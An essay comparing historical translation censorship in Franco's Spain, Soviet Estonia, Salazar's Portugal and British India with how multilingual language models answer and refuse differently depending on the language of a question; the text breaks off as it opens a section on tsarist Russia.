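# What historical translation censorship teaches about language-specific value shaping in AI models

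## Translation censorship and multilingual models: the background

In translation censorship, an authority controls which foreign works publishers may translate and what the translations may say. Censors can treat two languages of the same country differently. The 1955 Spanish edition of Anne Frank's diary, published under Francisco Franco's dictatorship, had cuts. A Catalan translation followed in 1959. *El franquismo frente a otras voces* (2023), a study of the two editions, describes Frank in its subtitle as buried in Spanish and uncovered in Catalan.

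Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also answer the same question differently in different languages. In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, Ko (2026), a member of Taiwan's parliament, asked a model from the American company NVIDIA whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China. The model answered yes with a probability of 0.03 in English and 0.91 in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China. When Ko wrote the same Chinese sentence in the Traditional characters used in Taiwan, the probability was 0.06.

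Under Spain's censorship system, a reader filled in a form and officials ratified the verdict, and many of the files survive in a state archive. No comparable record exists for the answer NVIDIA's model gave. The answer might come from a rule somebody wrote, from the mix of text the model learned from, or from a step nobody checked in Chinese, and the user would see the same words in each case. Historians of translation have long had to use two versions in two languages and an incomplete set of files to work out who changed a text and why, and people who test models face a similar task with less evidence.

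### The censor's office

Franco's Spain is a good example because historians have studied its censorship procedure closely. *On the Translation of Books under the Francoist Regime* (Meseguer, 2022) describes how the Press Law of 1938 set up what officials called prior censorship, which required publishers to submit a copy of every work before printing it. A censor read the copy and answered yes-or-no questions about whether it attacked dogma, morality, the regime and its institutions, or people who worked with the regime or had done so in the past.

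The form ended with a verdict that either authorised the book, as it stood or with deletions, or rejected it. When rejecting a book, the censor could also add a denunciation or put the author on a list of "cursed authors". Specialised readers and the officials in charge still had to ratify the first reader's report.

The questionnaire was meant to make the readers consistent, but it only partly worked. The law itself was vague. Among other things, it targeted writings that might "sow pernicious ideas among the intellectually weak", which left much to each reader's judgment. Meseguer cites research on the Spanish files for Albert Camus, where the censors clearly disagreed with one another. Even with a written procedure and a small staff, the verdict on a book depended partly on who read it.

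A second law, in 1966, ended the requirement that publishers submit books in advance. They could ask for an opinion through a "voluntary consultation" or simply print. But the authorities could still inspect published books and impose a heavy fine or seize the edition if they disliked one. The office also made growing use of "administrative silence", neither approving nor banning a book, which left the publisher to carry the risk. Some subjects that had been off limits for years became printable, but communism, anarchism, sexuality and the history of the regime since the Civil War were among the subjects that stayed closed.

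### Cutting in advance

The 1966 law shifted much of the work of censorship, and the consequences of a mistake, from the state to publishers. Publishers had already trimmed their own lists under the old law. Now they also watered down manuscripts before submitting them and pressed translators to take care with certain subjects. Beatriz de Moura, an editor whom Meseguer interviewed for an earlier study, spoke of the financial liability and the prospect of seeing an edition destroyed. Translators from the period remembered isolated cases of pressure from editors.

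This is self-censorship, and it distorts the statistics. Rejections fell after 1966, but part of the cutting had moved to a place where the office kept no record of it, so the drop in bans doesn't show that Spanish readers were getting more of what foreign authors had written. Meseguer is also wary of blaming translators who acted on their own initiative. In this account, the office's standards passed from censor to publisher to translator, until explicit orders were less necessary.

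Historians have difficulty establishing who made a given cut and why. The censorship office's files record what it demanded, but they are often thin or contradictory, and they do not show what a publisher removed before submitting the text or whether the printed book followed the censor's instructions. Comparing the translation with the original shows every gap, but not who made it. Some gaps are not censorship. A translator who turned "God damn it!" into "Maldita sea", which leaves God out, may have been protecting Catholic readers from blasphemy, or may have picked the curse that a Spaniard would use. Meseguer advises starting with the comparison of texts, because the discrepancies there are solid evidence, and then using the files, interviews and the history of the period to explain them.

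A person who tests a commercial model can usually do little more than compare texts. Without archival records, they have to rely on some knowledge of how developers build these systems.

### How a multilingual model is made

The first stage is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of text one token at a time. A token is typically a word or part of a word. Most of the text comes from the web. English is the dominant language, as Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *State media control influences large language models*.

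The languages also differ in who wrote the text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) presents a collection of 118 million state media articles and measures how much of the web text in various languages comes from such outlets. The share is substantial in several languages with little text online, and it reaches 17.8 percent for Uyghur. A developer who collects all the Uyghur text on the web therefore collects state media too, even without any political aim. Censorship removes text from the same pool. If a censor blocks a book's translation into a language, the book is also missing from the text a model could learn that language from, at least until somebody translates it.

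A model's answers tend to draw more heavily on training text in the language of the question, even though the model has one set of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for all languages. What it learns from Chinese text also affects its English answers to a degree. Waight and colleagues tested this on an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the learned parameters so that anyone can run and study it. They gave the model further pretraining on news scripted by the Chinese state. Its answers shifted in the government's favour, most strongly in Chinese. They also shifted in Japanese and, more weakly, in Korean, in line with how many tokens each language shares with Chinese.

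After pretraining, a model can continue a text but is not yet very useful as an assistant. Post-training then teaches it how to respond, including what to refuse. Developers show it examples of good answers and reward the answers that human raters or other models prefer. Language can affect this stage in at least two ways. The examples may be mostly in one language, so that the model follows a rule taught in English less reliably in Thai. Or the developer may check the result in only one language. NVIDIA states in its notes on the model that Ko tested that its bias testing was "constrained to English-language inputs". Post-training in English also does not necessarily undo what the model learned in pretraining. Waight and colleagues finished each of their experimental models with standard English-language post-training, and the slant in the Chinese answers remained.

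Developers can also use post-training to carry out a government's wishes. Chinese regulation requires generative AI providers to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. According to *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the state sets these kinds of boundaries and private companies have to turn them into working rules for their products. Spanish publishers were in much the same position after 1966.

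Finally, a restriction can sit outside the model in a service filter, which is software that blocks or replaces requests or answers without changing the model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) documents that when researchers sent politically sensitive questions in Mandarin through the programming interface of the Chinese company DeepSeek, some returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk". Other services appear to send a stock text instead. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) describes such refusals from two Russian systems, GigaChat and YandexGPT. If a filter works from a list of phrases, it only works in the languages the list includes.

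Many services also let a model search the web before it answers. A question in Russian will probably bring back more Russian pages than the same question in English, and the model writes its answer from those pages. The language of the question therefore affects which evidence the model uses, even if the model itself treats all languages alike.

Liu and colleagues note that a restriction in a company's service affects only that service, whereas one in the model's parameters is present in every copy of the model. If the model is open-weight, a tester can narrow down the cause by running it outside the service. Ko ran NVIDIA's model on a single graphics card, without any company's service or added instructions, so the gap between 0.91 and 0.03 must come from the model itself. Tracing the gap to particular training data is harder. NVIDIA discloses that some of the post-training data came from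 models made by Chinese developers, but the disclosure does not show whether those data influenced the answer on Taiwan. Pretraining text is an equally plausible source.

### Language-conditional behaviour and value shaping

This report uses "language-conditional behaviour" for the observed effect, in which a model answers the same request differently because of the language it is written in. It uses "value shaping" for the explanation, which covers anything in how a model is made, intended or not, that changes its judgements or its willingness to answer.

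The "because" in the first definition is hard to prove. Models also change their answers when a user rephrases a question within one language, so a difference between one English prompt and one Chinese prompt proves little. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had eleven models write passages on political topics in sixteen languages and measured where the passages meant to be neutral fell between the case for and the case against. About 88 percent of the variation was between prompts to the same model, in the same language and on the same topic, that differed only in things like genre, angle and phrasing. Language accounted for a good deal of the rest, about five times as much as the choice of model. But all eleven models received the same set of translated phrases, so, as Amayuelas and colleagues concede, their test cannot fully separate the effect of a language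 from the effect of those particular translations.

The definition also covers cases in which no authority has an interest. Switzerland has four national languages, and no office holds Romansh to a special standard. Yet *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) reports that the political positions of one model, Mistral, shifted most in Romansh, which has about 60,000 regular speakers. The shifts did not follow the real political divide between the country's language regions. The paper's explanation is that models process some languages differently from others, which is plausible for a language that small. This is language-conditional behaviour, and it also counts as value shaping because the definition does not require anyone to have intended the training to move the model's positions.

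Value shaping can also occur without language-conditional behaviour. For example, a developer might train a model to refuse a topic equally in every language. Comparing the model's responses across languages would not reveal this shaping.

Neither term implies intent, which matters because the word "censorship" suggests a deliberate censor. Waight and colleagues believe that state media's influence on the commercial models they studied has so far been indirect and unintentional. The governments were addressing their own citizens, and the developers were collecting text. Chinese rules on AI services, by contrast, are clearly intentional, and *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* finds that models from China refuse political questions at substantially higher rates than models from elsewhere. A single refusal is weaker evidence. In *What Large Language Models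 Do Not Talk About*, some of the answers counted as refusals were statements that the model did not know the politician in question.

### What the archives might predict

The archives are useful to a tester only if they suggest a hypothesis that a test could disprove. The Spanish record after 1966 suggests one, because open bans became rarer and quiet cuts more common once publishers carried the liability. Liu and colleagues make a related prediction, that an AI developer penalized for letting forbidden content through, but not for blocking too much, will prefer broad refusals to precise ones. The Spanish record suggests that a model might also block content without refusing, either by evading the request or by leaving the sensitive part out of its answer. If so, a model could refuse less often in one language than in another and still tell its users less in that language. Testers can check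 this by scoring what the answers contain as well as counting the refusals.

Other features of the Spanish system have no clear counterpart in AI models. The censor read a finished book, with a title and an author, and gave a verdict that people could later look up. A restriction on a model applies to requests that nobody has written yet, in any phrasing, and normally only the user who receives a refusal sees it. The censor also knew which language the book would appear in and could decide accordingly, while a model may treat two languages differently even though nobody made a decision about either. The question is therefore which patterns in the archives yield predictions we can test on a model, and which depended on having an office, a file and a person making the decision.

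## Regimes that held one language to stricter rules than another

In March 1878 the British government of India passed the Vernacular Press Act, formally an act "for the better control of publications in Oriental languages". It let a magistrate make the printer and publisher of an Indian-language newspaper sign a bond promising to print nothing likely to stir up disaffection with the government or hostility between races, castes and religions. If they broke the promise, the government could take their deposit and eventually their press, and they could not appeal to a court. The act did not apply to English-language newspapers, even those with Indian owners, so the *Amrita Bazar Patrika*, a Calcutta paper that had appeared in both Bengali and English, escaped it by switching entirely to English. The government repealed the act in 1882, under a new viceroy.

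Censors have rarely named a language in their rules so openly. In Franco's Spain, the restrictions on Catalan were largely a matter of practice, and officials could tighten or relax them without a new law. In Soviet Estonia, one series of translations had more freedom than other books because of how the state classified it. For about two decades, Spaniards could read far less foreign literature in Catalan than in Castilian (Spanish). Estonians, by contrast, could for about fifteen years buy some foreign works in Estonian that editors in Moscow would not print in Russian.

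### Catalan before 1962

Spanish censors applied their questionnaire to books in every language. Bacardí i Tomàs (2022), in *Catalan Translation and Francoism (1939-1975)*, describes a second control on Catalan, Basque and Galician as languages, and especially on translations into them. For most of the 1940s, censors rejected Catalan translations regardless of content, including prayer books and Greek tragedies as well as contemporary novels. Sartre and Tennessee Williams reached Spanish readers and theatregoers in Castilian long before they did in Catalan.

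After the Second World War the government began to tolerate some original writing in Catalan, such as harmless poetry and local history, but it kept translations banned for longer. Bacardí i Tomàs attributes this to the regime's wish to reduce Catalan culture to folklore, since translations would have connected it to the modern world. Some publishers issued translations illegally with a false city or year on the title page, for example Buenos Aires instead of Barcelona, or a date before 1936. Counts of Catalan translations based on printed dates are therefore wrong for these years.

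The first permits for Catalan translations came in 1948, for Carles Riba's *Odyssey* and Josep M. de Sagarra's *Divine Comedy*. Both required negotiations with senior officials in Barcelona and Madrid. The original and the translator had to have unquestionable prestige, and the edition had to be small and very expensive. Even then, the censors approved the books as poetic works rewritten by Riba and Sagarra, not as translations. The publisher Aymà got similar terms for a book of animal dialogues by the French novelist Colette. According to *La censura franquista en la traducció catalana de Set diàlegs de bèsties* (Manzano, 2020), the ministry allowed a short print run for collectors on condition that Aymà removed a crucial part of the text. The book came out in 1952.

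Also in 1952, Josep M. Cruzet of the Selecta publishing house asked to reprint Catalan translations from before 1939. To his surprise, the censors agreed, and he quietly printed revised versions. The series reached seventeen titles, by safe authors such as Daniel Defoe, Hans Christian Andersen and Mark Twain, before a run of refusals stopped it that year.

The conditions on these permits suggest that officials were limiting how many people a text reached, as well as judging its content. They accepted an expensive edition of Homer because hardly anyone would buy it. Similarly, when they began to allow translated plays in Catalan in the mid-1950s, they gave permission to amateur companies in small venues, often for one night only.

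### What the files of the 1960s show

Manuel Fraga became minister of information and tourism in 1962 and wanted the regime to look modern. From then on, according to Bacardí i Tomàs, language quietly stopped being a reason to approve or reject a book. Jané-Lligé (2013), in *Narrativa alemanya de postguerra*, quotes the writer Albert Manent on the origin of the decisive order. At a lunch in 1963, a Catalan poet who belonged to the Falange, Spain's fascist party, mentioned to Carlos Robles Piquer, the official in charge of censorship, that nobody was allowed to translate Georges Simenon, Martin Heidegger or the adventures of Tintin into Catalan. Robles Piquer promptly told his delegate in Barcelona that publishers could bring out in Catalan anything they could bring out in Castilian. Manent calls this "a bit of an accident". The regime's wish to look modern would probably have led to the change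 eventually, but the story suggests that the head of censorship did not know about one of his office's main restrictions.

The effect on publishing was immediate. Estany Freire (2020), in *Los efectos de la censura franquista sobre la traducción catalana de narrativa*, reprints the publisher Francesc Vallverdú's yearly counts of Catalan books. She also searched the state archive for the censorship files of foreign novels that first appeared in Catalan in the 1960s, and found 288. The table combines both sets of figures, listing each novel under the year its publisher applied.

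| Year | Books published in Catalan | Translations among them | Translated novels in the files | Novels passed with cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 183 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| 1962 | 270 | 49 | 3 | 0 |
| 1963 | 309 | 131 | 37 | 2 |
| 1964 | 368 | 186 | about 80 | 16 |
| 1965 | 430 | 236 | 78 | 9 |
| 1966 | 548 | 207 | 31 | 1 |
| 1967 | 469 | 171 | 23 | 8 |
| 1968 | 460 | 143 | 16 | 5 |
| 1969 | 393 | 113 | 6 | 0 |

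Vallverdú has no count for 1961, when the censors made cuts to one novel. That novel brings the total with cuts to 42, or about 15 percent of the files.

The share of novels with cuts was highest in 1967 and 1968, at around a third, just after the supposedly more liberal press law of 1966. But the numbers for those years are small, and publishers were submitting fewer translations anyway because they had printed more than the market could absorb. Estany Freire included only novels that reached print by 1969, so the sample omits any that the censors refused for good. Self-censorship also lowered the number of novels with official cuts. The censor who reviewed the Catalan version of Norman Mailer's *The Naked and the Dead* noted that the translation had softened some expressions, and then asked for more changes. Estany Freire concludes that self-censorship affected the novels more than official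 censorship did.

None of this shows whether Catalan was still at a disadvantage, because a cut rate of 15 percent could be high or low depending on what the censors did with the same novels in Castilian. Verdicts on Catalan translations also varied a good deal. The censors cut *Dr. No*, *Live and Let Die* and several other James Bond novels, but passed *Diamonds Are Forever* uncut after a second reader had checked it. If a Bond novel had come out uncut in Castilian but cut in Catalan, the language would not necessarily have been the reason.

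### The same book in two languages

The best evidence would be a single book that publishers submitted in both languages at the same time. Such cases are rare in the archives, but Günter Grass's short novel *Katz und Maus* (*Cat and Mouse*) comes fairly close. The Barcelona publisher Edicions 62 applied to print it in Catalan in 1967 and published it with cuts in 1968. The Castilian version came out five years later, in 1973, after what Jané-Lligé describes as several attempts and arduous negotiations by another publisher, Carlos Barral, to get a novel by Grass into print. The comparison is imperfect because different firms applied and the minister changed in between.

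The censors considered Grass's more famous novel, *The Tin Drum*, too dangerous to allow even in Catalan. They rejected a Castilian edition in 1959. In 1963 even Robles Piquer failed to get permission to import a Castilian translation printed in Mexico, though he argued that banning such a well-known novel would look bad abroad. Aymà tried in vain to publish the novel in Catalan in 1966.

Being in Catalan could help less notorious books get approved. *Carme Serrallonga (1909-1997), traduccions i censura* (Jané-Lligé, 2026), a study of a translator from German, concludes from the large body of research on the files that censors were more lenient with fiction and essays in Catalan than in Castilian. The reasoning appears in a 1964 report on Marcel Proust's *Swann in Love*. The censor thought that Proust's philosophy was mostly unorthodox and could harm some readers, but that hardly anyone would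 read such a difficult author, so there was no point in spending effort on him. Referring to Catalan, the censor added, "And it is going into a dialect, so much the better", and recommended approval.

That censor thought no better of Catalan than the officials who had banned it in the 1940s. They had seen the language as a threat to national unity, while he thought a dubious book would do little damage in it. Plays, however, put Catalan in front of a public audience, and censors were stricter with them than with plays in Castilian. So by the mid-1960s, which language had the stricter rules depended on whether the work was for reading or for performance.

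A missing translation is weaker evidence of stricter rules than a different verdict from the censors. Heinrich Böll's *The Clown*, which attacks the Catholic Church's accommodation with Nazism, was approved in Castilian only after two years of argument with the censors, and it did not appear in Catalan until 1982. Yet Jané-Lligé found no sign in the archive that anyone had applied to publish it in Catalan. The publisher Edicions 62 had other novels by Böll on its list and probably decided that this one wasn't worth the trouble. Counting it as a Catalan ban would be a mistake, even if fear of the censor was behind the decision.

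### Why the Catalan Anne Frank was fuller

The Catalan edition of Anne Frank's diary came out in 1959, three years before the general change of policy, when the censors still counted the language of a translation against it. So although it contains passages cut from the Castilian edition of 1955, it is not a clear case of leniency towards Catalan.

The date is part of the explanation. The regime had begun to open up moderately in the 1950s and was making concessions to improve its image abroad. Bacardí i Tomàs dates the change in Catalan publishing to 1957 and 1958, when translations of current works began to appear even though the law had not changed. The publisher also mattered, because the Catalan *Diari* came from Selecta, whose series of foreign classics the censors had stopped in 1952. Catalan publishers were trying to revive the culture of their language, and *El franquismo frente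 a otras voces* treats their determination to publish the diary as a challenge to the regime's worldview. Spaniards also knew the story much better by then. According to *Anne Frank in the ultra-Catholic Franco period*, the Broadway and Hollywood versions reached Spain in the second half of the decade. That would have made cuts in the book harder to justify, though this is an inference, and no censor is known to have written it.

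The two editions also had different translators and perhaps different source texts. María Isabel Iglesias Barba translated the 1955 edition from the English version of the diary, while Ramon Folch i Camarasa translated the Catalan edition from an unknown source text. Some small discrepancies could therefore come from an earlier translation rather than from changes made in Spain. Castilian readers outside Spain had another version, published in Buenos Aires in 1952.

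The editions differ in too many ways to show that censors in any given year were easier on Catalan, but comparing them does show that a ranking of languages by strictness can be out of date within a few years. A historian who knew only the general policy of the 1950s would have wrongly expected Catalan readers to get less of Anne Frank.

### How an Estonian series escaped Moscow's planners

The Soviet Union annexed Estonia in 1940, and under Stalin its censors severely restricted foreign literature there. Between 1945 and 1955, only 8 percent of the fiction published in Estonia was translated from works from outside the Soviet Union. In the 1960s, after Stalin's death and the relaxation known as the Thaw, the figure was 31 percent.

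One series, *Loomingu Raamatukogu* ("The Library of Creation"), went much further. The Estonian Writers' Union launched it in 1957 as a cheap supplement to its monthly magazine. In *Translating the Soviet Thaw in the Estonian context*, Monticelli (2020) counts 526 titles from 59 literatures up to 1973, more than 60 percent of them from outside the Soviet Union. The print run averaged about 20,000 copies an issue, or one for every fifty of the roughly one million Estonian speakers, and issues generally sold out in a couple of days.

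Much of the list followed what Moscow journals had printed, often within a year or two. But the editors also took risks of their own. They published Albert Camus's *The Plague* in 1963 and *The Stranger* in 1966, although Moscow had banned his work completely in the 1950s because he criticised the Soviet invasion of Hungary. In 1958 they printed Böll and Antoine de Saint-Exupéry, both of whom the main Russian journal for foreign literature had refused on ideological grounds. They published William Golding's *Lord of the Flies* in 1964, before any Russian translation. Monticelli says their 1966 edition of Franz Kafka's *The Trial* also came before any Russian translation, but a Moscow publisher had included the novel in a Russian collection of Kafka's work in 1965.

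The series could do this largely because the authorities treated it as a magazine. Estonia's state publishing house had to send its yearly and five-year plans to Moscow for approval by Glavlit, the Soviet censorship agency, but a magazine did not. *The Trial* therefore appeared in official statistics as a magazine issue rather than a book. Estonian censors also watched translations less closely than original Estonian writing, and the editors used this to publish Estonian originals, which attracted less attention in a series known for translations. These originals made up about one title in seven and helped fill the official quota for Soviet literature, which left more room for foreign authors.

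The exemption covered only the plans. Lange (2017) points out in *Editing in the Conditions of State Control in Estonia* that the local Glavlit office still read every issue before and after typesetting, and that an advance copy went to the clerk in Moscow responsible for Estonian literature. The clerk tried to stop an issue in 1970 and another in 1971, but both times the decision reached Tallinn, the Estonian capital, after the copies had sold out.

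### Acquaintance and chance

The local censors were occasionally stricter than Moscow. In 1965 they held up *The Manila Rope*, a Finnish comic novel set in Finland's war against the Soviet Union. The editor-in-chief, Otto Samma, took the matter to Moscow and learned that a Russian translation was already scheduled. He brought back a spoken message saying so, and the local office gave way. In the Soviet republics a Russian edition generally counted as proof that a book was safe. A year or two later the same office made Samma remove seven stories by Alexander Arosev from a collection of early Soviet fiction because Arosev was still on a list of banned authors. It allowed work by Isaac Babel and Boris Pilnyak in the same volume, though Stalin's regime had executed all three writers.

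More often the censors let things through, partly because of personal connections. In such a small republic an editor was likely to know the people in the censor's office. The official who read the proofs of the series had been at university with one of its editors, Lembe Hiedel. Samma knew the head of the Estonian Communist Party from their wartime work in radio, and in the spring of 1968 he shared a hospital ward with the head of the local Glavlit.

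The editors also learned how to get texts past the censorship office. They handed in risky texts in summer, when most of the staff were away and the rest were reluctant to be there. Sometimes they submitted several difficult manuscripts together, so that a censor who had marked passages in the first would find worse ones in the second and go back to erase the earlier marks. The series had to appear regularly, which made it awkward to ban several issues at once.

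Luck also affected which works appeared in Estonian. Václav Havel's play *The Memorandum* was published in 1968, at the height of the reform movement in Czechoslovakia. The scholar Yuri Lotman had brought a typescript back from Prague, and a colleague passed it to Hiedel, who gave it to a translator from Czech she happened to meet on the way. John Milton's *Areopagitica*, a 1644 argument against censoring books before publication, was planned for 1973. It would probably have appeared under the old arrangement if Hiedel had met her deadline, but by the time it could have gone to press, a new editor-in-chief had to submit the plans to Moscow, and Moscow banned it. It was not published in Estonian until 1987.

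Much of this comes from Hiedel's memoirs, and Lange warns that the record as a whole tends towards heroic history. Editors and censors settled most things face to face or by telephone, so there is often no document to check the memoirs against. The magazine exemption and its end are better documented. In 1973 the authorities removed Samma and Hiedel and made the series submit its publication plans to Moscow. The Soviet Union also joined the Universal Copyright Convention, and contracts with foreign authors now had to go through Moscow too.

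### Political status and supervision

Estonians could also read work that the exemption did not cover. In 1968 Mikhail Bulgakov's *The Master and Margarita* came out in Estonian as a book, outside the series. Soviet readers of Russian then had only a cut version from a Moscow magazine, and they got no book edition until 1973. A small readership may have made officials less anxious about the Estonian edition, as it did for the censor who was glad to see Proust translated into Catalan.

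The number of speakers alone is a poor guide to how strictly a regime will censor translations into a minor language. Control may be tighter because of the language's political status, or looser because fewer people supervise it. Franco's government regarded the public use of Catalan as a political problem in itself, so for twenty years an official had a reason to refuse a translation before opening it. Estonian had far fewer speakers than Catalan, but Moscow's planners had no comparable objection to foreign novels in Estonian, and few people in Moscow could have read them. Both effects can also apply to the same language at different times, as they did to Catalan before and after 1962. Predicting whether control will be tighter or looser requires knowing what the authority thinks of the language and who can check what appears in it.

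## Regimes that allowed the original and banned the translation

In 1939 a Portuguese censor reported on *The Press*, in which the British journalist Henry Wickham Steed condemned censorship in totalitarian countries. The censor did not object to the book in English, as a work of study, but thought a Portuguese translation "brings no advantage" given the author's one-sided opinions.

Franco's officials distrusted Catalan itself, whereas the Portuguese censors worried about how many people could read a book once it was in Portuguese. Anyone in the country who was literate could read a translation, while a book in English or French would reach only a small, educated public. Seruya (2018), in *Misérias e Esplendores da Tradução no Portugal do Estado Novo*, argues that the censors feared translation because they saw it as a way of democratising culture. The dictator, António de Oliveira Salazar,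 held similar views and considered it more urgent to form an elite than to teach everyone to read.

The distinction between a French book and its Portuguese translation came from the censors' practice rather than the regulations. A 1936 rule barred foreign publications if their content would not have been acceptable in a Portuguese one. Taken literally, it would have treated the original and the translation alike.

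### The reading reports

Portugal's book censors worked from 1934 until the revolution of 1974. Newspapers and plays needed approval in advance, but books generally did not. The political police took suspicious titles from bookshops, the post office intercepted parcels, and the censors judged the books they received. Gombár (2017), in *English-Language Books Censored during Wartime in Estado Novo Portugal*, notes that some publishers submitted books before printing them because a later seizure could bankrupt the firm. In 1958, for example, the publisher Portugália asked for permission to translate Alberto Moravia's novel *La Ciociara*, and the censors refused.

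One censor read each book and proposed a verdict, which a superior confirmed or overruled. In the 1950s there were about twenty regular censors, most of them army officers. Most also knew several foreign languages, which was rare in Portugal at the time. Unlike the Moscow officials responsible for Estonian books, they could usually check what they were approving.

The censors numbered their reports up to 10,011, but 22.4 percent are missing, which leaves about 7,800. Seruya doubts that the lost reports would change the general picture, because the reasoning in the others is so regular. The gaps matter more for comparing two versions of one book. If the losses were random, both reports on a book reviewed twice would survive only about 60 percent of the time. The losses are also uneven, and Gombár puts the missing share at 34 percent during Portugal's colonial war in Africa (1961 to 1974).

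### Allowed in French, refused in Portuguese

The censors explained their reasoning most fully in the case of Caryl Chessman, a prisoner on death row in California. His memoir reached them in 1956 in a French translation. They warned in their report that it could do great harm to adolescents and unbalanced people, so bookshops should not put it on open sale, though interested scholars could buy it. They saw no point in a Portuguese translation, because anyone educated enough to learn from the book could read it in English or in an existing translation. The final decision banned any Portuguese translation, including any that might arrive from Brazil.

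The censors had reached a similar verdict in 1955 on *Kaputt*, Curzio Malaparte's book about the Second World War. They found the French text "tolerable" but banned a translation, on the grounds that international politics made it better to leave some facts forgotten. In 1961 they let Françoise Sagan's novel *Les Merveilleux Nuages* circulate in French but expressly prohibited it in Portuguese. According to *Le crayon bleu de la censure* (Pimenta Gonçalves, 2017), they banned *L'Espoir*, André Malraux's novel of the Spanish Civil War, in 1948. They released it only in French in 1964, when Malraux was a French government minister.

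The censors banned Colette's novel *Chéri* in 1950 for pornography and an excess of illustrations. They lifted the ban in 1965, partly because times had become more daring and partly because the French state had given Colette an official funeral. Yet in a 1969 report they still found the novel unfit for publicity, "especially in Portuguese translation", on the grounds that translation would help its evil spread and sink in.

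Chessman wrote in English and Malaparte in Italian, so the versions the censors tolerated were themselves translations. The censors cared about who could read a text, and little about whether it was the original. Spanish was probably a weaker barrier than French, since a Portuguese reader can follow much of it without lessons. In 1952 a censor judged an Argentine translation of a book by the sexologist Havelock Ellis suitable for scholars and their libraries, but objected to selling it in "a cheap translation" that less educated people could afford.

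Censors sometimes banned books in French too. One censor thought that Christian Carel's novel *Une femme à hommes* could pass because few people would read it in French, but the office banned it as too realistic. Another conceded that doctors might have a use for a French book about homosexuality, but recommended a ban because anyone could buy it once it was in shop windows.

### Why the totals point the other way

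In the 1950s, the censors banned a larger share of French books than of Portuguese translations, the opposite of what one might expect if they were more lenient with foreign languages. Seruya counts about 1,900 books that the censors read in that decade and gives the make-up of the approved and the banned ones. These figures and the totals for each group imply the approximate ban rates in the last column.

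| Books read in the 1950s | Share of all approved books | Share of all banned books | Implied ban rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals in Portuguese | 35% | 12% | about 21% |
| Translations made in Portugal | 20% | 7% | about 22% |
| Translations made in Brazil | 7% | 10% | about 53% |
| Books in French | 33% | 58% | about 58% |
| Books in Spanish, English or Italian | 5% | 13% | about 67% |

The most likely explanation is that the foreign books and the translations were different titles. Police and postal clerks supplied most of the foreign books and were looking for suspicious ones, though the clerks had poor judgment and also sent in Sophocles. Lisbon publishers chose what to translate knowing that a ban would be expensive, so they would have avoided the riskiest titles.

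The Brazilian translations support this explanation. They were also in Portuguese, but publishers in Brazil had little reason to choose titles with Lisbon's censors in mind. The censors banned more than half of them, a share nearly as high as for the French books. If language alone had decided the verdicts, translations published in Brazil and Portugal should have had similar ban rates.

The totals therefore can't show whether the censors favoured foreign languages. Testing that requires verdicts on different versions of the same book, and there are far fewer such verdicts.

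### The same verdict in both languages

In some cases, the censors banned the original as well. Katharine Stewart-Murray, the Duchess of Atholl, was a former Conservative member of the British parliament who visited Spain in 1937 and publicly supported the Republican government. Salazar supported Franco, and in 1938 the censors banned her book, *Searchlight on Spain*, in both English and French. The censors' report gives no reason and notes only that the director had read the book himself. Gombár cites Seruya's suggestion that the office took special care because Salazar was trying to persuade London to accept Franco. If so, the small readership for books in English would have done little to reassure the censors, since it included the people in Lisbon whom Salazar most wanted to convince.

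In 1962 Portugal's censors banned the French edition of Simone de Beauvoir's first novel, *L'Invitée*, for immorality. When the Brazilian translation arrived that year, they declared it "automatically prohibited" because the original was banned. They also banned the French edition of *Djamila Boupacha* in 1962, a book she wrote with the lawyer Gisèle Halimi about an Algerian woman whom French soldiers had tortured. But according to Seruya, Portugália published that book in Portuguese in 1966, so readers in Portugal could buy the translation while the original was banned.

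Ernest Hemingway's *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, which sides with the Republicans in the Spanish Civil War, also doesn't fit the pattern. In 1949 a censor reluctantly passed the Portuguese translation because it had been circulating for years. In 1955 a different censor wrote a separate report on a French translation. Gombár takes this as evidence of poor coordination within the office. The second censor may not have known that the first report existed, so the two reports are not good evidence of a considered policy on the two languages.

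The interval also matters because the censors changed their minds, as they did about *Chéri*. In 1955 they banned Jean-Paul Sartre's play *Les Mains sales* as communist propaganda that the public could easily absorb. Five years later they reread it, decided that it exposed the immorality of communists, and allowed it. Verdicts several years apart can therefore differ for reasons unrelated to language. The Chessman ruling is better evidence because the censors compared the French and Portuguese versions in a single decision.

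### What became of the banned sexology books

The reports record the censors' decisions, but not what people in Portugal could get. In *A Revolução e os livros censurados no Estado Novo*, Moniz searched Porbase, a catalogue of Portuguese library holdings, for 143 banned works of popular sexology. She found no trace of 99. She found a pre-1974 edition of another 39: 21 Brazilian translations, 10 Portuguese translations, 7 books in French and 1 in English. The other five appeared only in Portuguese translations from 1974 or later.

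Of the 39 titles that seem to have circulated under the dictatorship, 31 did so in Portuguese, contrary to what the Chessman ruling would suggest. Banned fiction with erotic content shows the same pattern. Among 844 such titles, Moniz found pre-revolutionary Portuguese translations of 183 and French editions of only 58.

Library catalogues may partly explain this, because a library is more likely to hold a book printed in Portugal than a French copy that a doctor in Oporto ordered by post. Timing also matters, because bans usually came after publication and the police could not find every copy. Europa-América published *O Sexo e a Sociedade*, a translation from English, in 1959. The censors banned it in 1961, and the firm reissued it in 1963. Some bans on foreign editions also failed to prevent a later translation. Kenneth Walker's book on the physiology of sex, banned in 1952 under its Spanish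 title, appeared in Portuguese in 1967.

The 99 titles without a trace don't prove that the bans worked. Publishers were free to translate everything on the list when censorship ended, yet Moniz found only 5 of the sexology titles and 38 of the literary ones published in Portugal for the first time from 1974 on. Most of the rest had probably gone out of date or had never interested publishers much. In 1953 the censors banned Knut Hamsun's novel *Hunger*, which is in the catalogue in a 1928 French edition. It first came out in Portugal in 2008, and the censors can't have caused the last 34 years of that delay.

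### Italian, Russian and Polish under the tsars

From 1828, the Russian Empire's Committee of Foreign Censorship examined books printed abroad, while the ordinary censors dealt with translations made inside the empire. In their study of the committee, *Комитет цензуры иностранной как институт культурного трансфера*, Bodrova and Guskov (2026) use the archives of both bodies to follow Italian literature from the 1830s to the 1850s.

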